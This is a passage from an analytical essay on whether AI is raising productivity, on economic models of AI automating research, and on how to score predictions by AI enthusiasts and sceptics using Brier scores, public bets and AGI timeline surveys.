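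Another test is whether productivity has improved most in the industries that use AI most. Syverson found that it has, but the correlation is weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail weakens it most, because productivity there rose sharply although few retailers use AI. The correlation more than doubles without retail, but Syverson admits that it is risky to exclude an industry that doesn't fit the pattern after seeing the results. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) also found faster productivity growth in industries that use more AI. But a few industries accounted for most of the national gain, and differences in AI adoption explained little of it.

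Imas (2026), in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, wrote in March that newly revised figures were showing signs of gains from AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the study of young workers' jobs, said in February that a "productivity take-off" was visible, after officials cut their count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. If output stayed the same, 403,000 fewer jobs in a workforce of about 160 million would raise output per worker by about 0.25%. The revision does change the productivity estimate, but it doesn't identify the cause.

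The statistics are also too imprecise to test an estimate as small as Acemoglu's. Officials recently revised the second quarter's annualised growth from 1.4% to 2.1%. That 0.7-point revision is about ten times the annual effect he expected from AI.

### "Not yet" or "not much"

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." A productivity boom followed from 1995 to 2004. Fortune notes that commentators now apply Solow's paradox to AI. Gains from AI could be missing from the productivity figures because they haven't arrived, because statisticians can't measure them, or because they are small.

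The productivity J-curve, an idea from Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson, combines delay with poor measurement. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units of output a year. For one year, five of them stop their normal work to redesign the firm's processes for AI. Output falls to 95, so measured productivity falls by 5%, although the firm has built something valuable. If the five had built an office instead, statisticians would have counted it as output. Once the new processes work, the 100 employees produce 110 units, so measured productivity rises by 16% from its low point. This overstates the improvement because the statistics also leave the new processes out of the firm's inputs.

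For earlier technologies, the three economists found that the initial understatement could last well over a decade and add up to more than 10%. This makes the J-curve plausible, but it is also a very convenient explanation for anyone whose forecast has failed. We would expect flat productivity both at the bottom of a J-curve and if AI did little. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote in February that there might or might not be a J-curve for AI.

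GDP does not count benefits that have no price. If a tenant asks a free chatbot about a lease instead of paying a lawyer $200, the tenant may be better off, but GDP falls unless the $200 is spent on something else. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith, 2026) cites studies that found large gains to households from e-commerce and good internet access. Free AI may well have similar benefits. Such benefits can support a claim that AI makes people better off, but not a forecast that GDP will grow by 10% a year.

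Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a growing productivity gap between industries with high and low exposure to AI, for productivity gains that accompany investment, and for lasting changes in the exposed labour market. The table below includes the first of these, along with other indicators that would help to distinguish a delayed effect from a small one.

| What to measure | If large gains are coming | If AI does little |
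|---|---|---|
| Firms that reorganised around AI several years ago | They pull ahead of similar firms | They perform like similar firms |
| Industries that use AI most | Their lead in productivity growth widens | Their lead stays as it was before 2022 |
| Share of working hours that involve AI | Low but rising, with gains where it is high | High, with little gain |
| Prices of work that AI does well, such as translation | They fall, and people buy more | They hardly change |

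American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* cites a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, in which 69% of businesses reported using AI. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption at American firms as widespread but shallow, with measured gains smaller than executives perceive. Soto and colleagues found that productivity has grown faster in the industries most exposed to AI, but that this pattern has changed little over time. Shallow use favours the "not yet" explanation, because people gain little from a tool they rarely use. That explanation would be much weaker if firms used AI heavily for several years and still performed no better than their competitors.

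### If AI automates research

The estimates so far treat AI as a way to do existing work more cheaply. Some economists and AI researchers expect far larger effects because AI could also do the research that improves AI. Their argument has five steps:

1. Long-run growth comes from new ideas, and finding ideas takes researchers.
2. Ideas get harder to find, so a fixed number of researchers can't keep growth going at a steady rate.
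3. The human population grows slowly, but anyone with enough computing power can run more copies of an AI researcher.
4. AI researchers find ways to run AI on less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them.
5. If each round of research makes the next round sufficiently larger, progress accelerates. Better AI and robots then take over the rest of the economy's work, and the extra output pays for more machines.

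The fifth step depends on a number that economists call the return to research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines it for efficiency as the number of times the supply of automated research labour doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if this number, r, is above one. In the simplest case, where AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take:

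| Return (r) | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

With a return of 2, the equation gives infinitely many doublings within about three and a half years. That can't happen, since chips and energy are limited, but even a few such doublings would be an enormous change. With a return of 0.5, the same complete automation of research leads to a slowdown.

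Recursive self-improvement requires AI to become both more efficient and more capable. If AI can't do some essential research tasks, people must still do them, and their speed limits progress however many copies of the AI are running. Without better efficiency, the number of AI researchers stays fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that the loop could run short of data, human labour, or computing power for experiments and training. For example, if a thousand AI researchers share enough chips for ten experiments, they will spend most of their time waiting.

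Jones and Tonetti (2026) make the main economic reply in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They find that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour on individual tasks, so automation has been a major source of growth. But people still do the tasks that improve slowly, and these "weak links" hold back total output. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their paper for 4% more output by 2040 and a growth explosion that might be detectable only after 2100. A summary of a talk on Jones and Tonetti's paper for Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, gives the delay from weak links as 75 years.

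These economists don't rule out explosive growth. Jones calls faster growth "distinctly possible" but argues that it requires automating the vast majority of weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

The bottleneck formula shows how both can be right. Bottlenecks limit growth at any given moment, but the speed of automation determines how fast that limit rises. The limit is 2 when AI does half of the work, 4 when it does three-quarters, and 8 when it does seven-eighths, so it doubles each time the share left to people halves. If that share halves every ten years, the limit rises by about 7% a year, and if it halves every two years, by about 41%.

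Much of the disagreement is therefore about when automation will happen. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, Bayesian Investor reports that growth in Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner and growth to reach at least 30% as a result. An economy doubles in 35 years at 2% growth, in under six at 13% and in under three at 30%.

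Evidence that AI can do research has become much stronger in 2026, especially in mathematics. Carollo and colleagues mention AI's resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, as a sign that AI is speeding up research. They expect large and lasting productivity gains, though they find only small ones so far. But mathematicians need no laboratory and can check a proof at once, and agents in the shadow evaluations failed at the research itself. Growth of 30% would also require automation well beyond research, in construction, care work and the manufacture of chips and robots. A forecaster who expects such growth by 2040 has to explain how those industries could change within 14 years, because faster software research would leave most of their slow steps in place.

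## Keeping score of predictions by enthusiasts and sceptics

On 31 August 2026 Elon Musk predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level. In April 2024 he had guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026), Gary Marcus argues that Musk simply postponed the date. He also blames journalists for repeating Musk's predictions without checking Musk's record. Marcus offered to bet Musk a million dollars against each prediction and got no reply.

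Both predictions have a date but no probability and no test for whether they came true. A version that anyone could score might be: "By 31 December 2027, one AI system on public sale will beat the best of ten professionals on each of 50 computer-based tasks chosen by sceptics. Experts will judge the work without knowing who did it. Probability: 70%." The forecaster has to supply the probability, because a critic who assumes that Musk meant 100% may make him look worse than he deserves.

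### The Brier score

The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, someone who gave it a 10% chance scores (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, while someone who gave it 50% scores 0.25. The last column below shows the average score if the true chance is 70%.

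| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The honest forecast of 70% does best on average. A forecaster who exaggerates to 100% does worse than one who says 50% and so claims to know nothing.

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because events with a 10% chance sometimes happen, so scorers average over many questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives averages of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and 0.101 for the language model GPT-4.5. Such averages are comparable only if the questions are about equally hard, since anyone can score close to zero on easy questions, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

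*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) is a good model. In each of five areas, including video games and maths, it names one task that AI has about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If the probabilities are right, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Ten successes would suggest that the forecasts underestimated AI, and none that they overestimated it. The author published a provisional score in August with a lot of help from two AI models, but a person with no stake in the result would be a better judge.

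### Predictions of rapid success

AI researchers and executives have a long record of promising too much too soon.

| Who and when | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, AI pioneer, 1965 | Within 20 years, machines will be able to do any work a man can do | False in 1985 and still false |
| Marvin Minsky, AI pioneer, 1967 | Within a generation, the problem of creating AI will be largely solved | False, though "a generation" and "largely" are vague |
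| Bill Gates, head of Microsoft, from 1997 | Speech recognition will be mainstream by 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 or 2015 | He kept having to give new dates |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI will outperform radiologists within five years, so people should stop training as radiologists | Hospitals still need radiologists |
| Musk, 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025 | False |
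| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will be writing 90% of code in three to six months | False by September 2025 |

The exact words matter in several of these cases. People who quote Hinton often leave out his next remark, that it might take ten years, a deadline that passed only in 2026. His advice to stop training was wrong on either deadline. The list of Gates's dates is a summary compiled by Matthew Paul Thomas in 2005, which *The AI Illusion* (Pieraccini, 2026) repeats. Scoring Gates requires his original statements, because "mainstream" could mean that most computers include speech recognition or that most people use it. Roberto Pieraccini, who worked on speech technology, admits to making the same kind of promise in the 1990s.

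Amodei didn't specify whose code his forecast covered, or whether to measure it in lines. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor judges the forecast false "in the relevant sense" and rejects the number of lines as a measure. But Anthropic's programming agent was soon writing about 90% of its own code, so the forecast was roughly right for that product, though too early for code in general.

Another forecast on Taylor's list gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, in 2025. None did, so the forecast scores 0.36, worse than a guess of 50%. OpenAI released a proof for one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, but the score stays at 0.36 because the forecast specified 2025. Still, this forecast was a much better guide to the pace of progress than Simon's, because it was off by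 nine months and his is now off by more than 40 years.

Taylor found that most of the scored predictions about 2025 overestimated AI. She warns that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect a lot from AI. Her list is a convenience sample, so it can't show that forecasters in general expect too much.

### Predictions of limits

Sceptics have also been wrong, often about abilities they thought machines would not match. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it was generally intelligent, in which case it might prefer to talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

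Marcus published his essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. If the headline meant that making neural networks bigger would soon stop improving them, it was wrong. The essay also argued that neural networks would need help from symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules. That claim has held up better, since the most famous AI proofs of 2026 relied on Lean, a symbolic proof checker. The headline gave no date or test, so each side can still claim to have been right.

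Taylor also got a prediction wrong. In 2023 she expected that AI in 2025 would still fail to solve some word puzzle that was close to a particular example and easy for people. She later marked this false and wrote that she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* admits a similar error in forecasts for 2026. By February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 could at least sometimes solve 14 of 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, though it solved only four reliably.

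Forecasters also missed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. Zvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of AI disaster, as saying that only a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof in 2035. Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that someone asked him at a dinner the night before the announcement whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

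In these examples, people mostly underestimated AI on tasks with a clear score, such as maths and programming, and overestimated it in jobs and products. This fits the earlier finding that progress has been fastest where a program can check the answer. But these examples are famous, and predictions that were badly wrong are more likely to become famous. To compare the two sides fairly, a researcher would need to choose the people and the period first, collect every dated prediction they made, and only then look at the results.

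### How deflationary critiques go wrong

Five mistakes are common, and a reader can usually spot them without technical knowledge.

| Mistake | How it shows | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Testing an old or free model | The critic gives no model name, setting or date | Does the best current model still fail? |
| Generalising from one failure | A single odd answer stands for everything the system does | How often does it fail on 100 similar cases? |
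| Moving the standard after it is met | A requirement appears only after the result | Did earlier human work have to meet it? |
| Inferring falsehood from motive | The argument stops once it has shown who profits | What is the evidence for the claim itself? |
| Making claims no result could refute | Every success gets the same explanation | What would change the critic's mind? |

A critique that was fair when written can be misleading a year later. Marcus's *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* reprints a list from summer 2025 of things that language models did badly, including telling the time, counting letters, following the rules of chess, and planning. He doubted that developers would solve them all within two to three years. That forecast isn't due yet, but the item on planning is already out of date, since Gemini 3.1 Pro has matched the best planning programs on hard tasks.

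*I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, by the essayist Freddie deBoer, contains several of these mistakes. DeBoer writes that AI systems have no model of the world, and supports this with one invented detail about a pool hall in a psychiatric hospital. He also argues that people shouldn't trust Amodei's forecasts because Amodei has an "immense personal, financial, and social stake" in them. That stake is a good reason to check what Amodei says, but it can't show that he is wrong. DeBoer also mentions Amodei's missed deadline for code, which is much better evidence.

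deBoer's main rule is to consider only what AI does now and ignore all predictions. This protects him from hype, but he also assumes that tomorrow will be mostly like today, which is itself a prediction. To his credit, he then offered to bet on the next three years with the blogger Scott Alexander, and a bet is something he can lose.

It can be hard to tell whether a critic has moved the standard. After the Riemann proof, the philosophers of mathematics De Toffoli and Duede (2026) proposed in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be intelligible to people and give them insight, and concluded that the AI proofs don't qualify. Although the timing looks suspicious and the article's introduction calls the definition radical and new, mathematicians have long wanted proofs that explain. Philosophers raised the same worry in the 1970s, when a computer checked the many cases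 in the proof of the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians now accept. Anyone who rejects the Riemann proof because people can't follow it should say whether they reject the four-colour proof too.

Sceptics may also accept a weak rebuttal because they welcome its conclusion. On the day of the Riemann announcement, someone claimed online to have found a fatal flaw in the proof. *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) reports that accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers spread the claim and that Marcus helped amplify it. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library said they had full confidence in the proof. Anyone could run the checking program in a matter of hours, so there was little reason to take sides before the result came in.

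### Bender and Hanna's case

In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "AI" is a marketing term for many unrelated kinds of automation. They say companies use the term to justify taking other people's writing and art, cutting jobs and replacing public services with cheap imitations. They think warnings of superintelligence also help the companies by making their products look powerful. They do accept well-tested software with a narrow purpose, such as spell-checkers and programs that show radiologists which parts of a scan need attention.

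They advise asking what a system automates, who benefits, who gets hurt and how it was tested. These are good questions however capable the system is. A hospital that replaced nurses with a chatbot, for example, would need to answer them even if the chatbot had passed every exam.

The case is weaker as a guide to ability. A term can help sell products whether or not they work. Bender and Hanna also treat text generators as systems that only imitate language, and a purely dismissive version of that view is hard to reconcile with the machine-written proofs and programs of 2026. Because most of their claims concern power and harm, few have dates, which makes them hard to score.

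### Marcus's case

Marcus makes more forecasts, so he has more chances to be proved wrong. He thinks language models are too unreliable for many uses, that more data and computing power won't fix this, and that AGI won't arrive this decade. He doesn't say AGI is impossible, and he wants much more work on safety even if it is 10 to 20 years away.

In Marcus (2026), *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, he calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and then gives three reasons for not reading too much into it:

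1. Alpöge, a gifted mathematician at Anthropic, guided the work for months.
2. The proof depended on Lean and on a library of over two million lines that people had built for mathematics, and biology and business have nothing comparable.
3. Deep Blue's victory was also amazing, and its methods turned out to be of little use outside chess.

The second point is the strongest, and the shadow evaluations support it, because agents that could do all the engineering still failed at open-ended research. The first is true but incomplete. In the announcement that Zvi reprints, Alpöge writes that he set the direction but that Claude "far outpaced" him near the finish. The chess comparison is the weakest point. Deep Blue could only play chess, while the models that write proofs also write software, and in 2026 AI produced proofs in many areas of mathematics. Marcus's argument doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's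 expectation that the same methods will work on anything that can be definitely tested, including the work of improving AI.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024 Marcus agreed on a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Brundage expects fast progress, and he wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by then.

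| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, understand a new novel, write short biographies without made-up facts, learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The very best people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays, make Nobel-calibre discoveries, turn any published proof into a form that a computer can check |

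If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage should accept only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. According to the terms, readers should not infer Marcus's own probability from the odds.

This bet is a much better test than most public arguments about AI. Both men agreed on the tasks, the deadline and a panel of judges, and they accept that eight successes would be strong evidence of general ability. The judges can count a task as feasible even if nobody has built a system for it, as long as doing so would take no more than about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. This rule is fair to Brundage, because some tasks have little commercial value and so nobody may have built systems for them, but it also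 gives the judges a lot to decide.

In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* together gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. His bet implied a 91% chance. On the Brier scale, where lower is better, the forecasters will score 0.69 and Brundage about 0.01 if he wins. If he loses, they will score 0.03 and he will score 0.83.

On 2 September 2026 Marcus put the number of tasks AI had solved at "approximately zero". This count comes from a party to the bet, not the judges, and it looks low. Taylor thought AI could perhaps already pass the reading task at the end of 2025. Claude has since helped write a checkable proof of 17 million lines. The task in the bet is slightly different, because a system must convert 20 published papers from different areas of mathematics without a failure, but the proof makes success look much more likely.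 High scores on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video game task, although those games are small puzzles.

Marcus is still more likely to win, because he needs only three tasks to remain unsolved. Even if AI does everything in the first two rows, Brundage still needs it to do two of the four hardest tasks. Converting proofs could well be one, but the other would have to be a great book, a great screenplay, or a paradigm-shifting discovery with little or no human help. The judges might accept one of this year's mathematical results as such a discovery, but they would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science and how much people helped.

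### The joint statement

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out what the two sides agree on. It followed a workshop that July where people from both sides tried and failed to find strong disagreements about the near future. Both sides think AI will be at least as important as the internet and will remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, which they think probably won't be before 2029. They also agree that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend, and that today's AI should not control critical systems.

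Much of the statement is hard to score. The authors thought it "possible" that AI would match experts on nearly all current benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, perhaps even on ARC-AGI-3. They also said they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. Forecasts like these are almost impossible to get wrong, because they don't commit to whether the event will happen.

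The authors shared a firmer expectation that in early 2029 AI would probably not be able to discover new science independently. Six months later, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. If mathematics counts as science, both sides were too cautious; otherwise, the forecast has not yet been proved wrong. Either way, agreement between opponents is weaker evidence than it seems when they all base their forecasts on the same recent past.

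The two sides still disagree about what comes later. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The three signatories who worked on *AI 2027* gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035, two to four years later than the dates they gave when they published the scenario. In early 2026 they scored their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). According to a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, progress had been about 65% as fast as they predicted, but AI's contribution to speeding up its own development was only 17% of what they had predicted. The second figure matters more, because their scenario depends on AI automating AI research. By *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), their expected dates had become slightly earlier again.

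### Current forecasts of AGI

Public forecasts now range from "already here" to the middle of the century, and they are not all about the same thing.

| Forecaster | What has to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | An agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars | Already |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | Minimal AGI, which does the mental tasks most people can do | 50% by 2028, as of September |
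| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Three authors of *AI 2027* | Almost everything people do, as well as the best people but faster and cheaper | 2030, 2033 and 2035 (medians, November 2025) |
| Superforecasters | Better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2047 (median) |
| AI experts | The same | 2050 (median) |
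| Marcus | All human cognitive abilities | Not this decade |

Huang's entry shows how much a claim can depend on its definitions. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), he also put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. In the same article, Greg Brockman calls OpenAI "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI. His figure describes how far along OpenAI is rather than a probability, so it can't be given a Brier score.

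Legg told the Financial Times in September that he was comfortable with his 50% estimate, according to CNA. In late November he provisionally raised it to 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. "By 2028" and "before 2028" could differ by a year, so a scorer would need to settle which he meant.

Hassabis has changed his estimate more. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that it went from five to ten years in December 2025, to around 2030 in May, to two to three years in October. He hasn't obviously lowered his standard. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes his "Einstein Test", in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to work out general relativity. Changing a forecast in response to evidence is good practice, but a scorer should keep every version,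 because otherwise a forecaster who revises often enough will always seem to have been right. Hassabis also told Axios that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments take the subject seriously, which is another reason to ask him for a probability.

The dates for experts and superforecasters come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May. To count as AGI in the survey, a system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the dates would be later. The experts' figures give a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% × 50%) and reach 50% only in the late 2050s.

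Definitions account for part of the spread, but for Legg the choice between minimal and full AGI moves the date by only three to six years. The gap between Hassabis and the experts is about 20 years. *AI 2027* also predicts something at least as demanding as the survey's AGI, and predicts it 12 to 20 years sooner. Most of that gap must come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve and whether it will speed up its own development.

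We won't be able to score the 2050 forecast for a long time, but the same survey also asked about the end of 2026. Forecasters estimated the longest task, measured by how long it takes a human, that AI would complete 80% of the time on METR's tests by then. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, and Naam later gave 4 hours for the same model. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours, but for 50% success on harder tasks. Even if the figure for 80% success is only a fifth of that, or 5.4 hours, it is well above both forecasts.

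So the panel probably underestimated how fast AI would progress on a benchmark, as forecasters had with maths. Its AGI forecast may not be equally wrong, because the definition of AGI covers every desk job and depends on much more than software tasks. But the survey came before the autumn's mathematical results, and the panel's members might well give earlier dates today.
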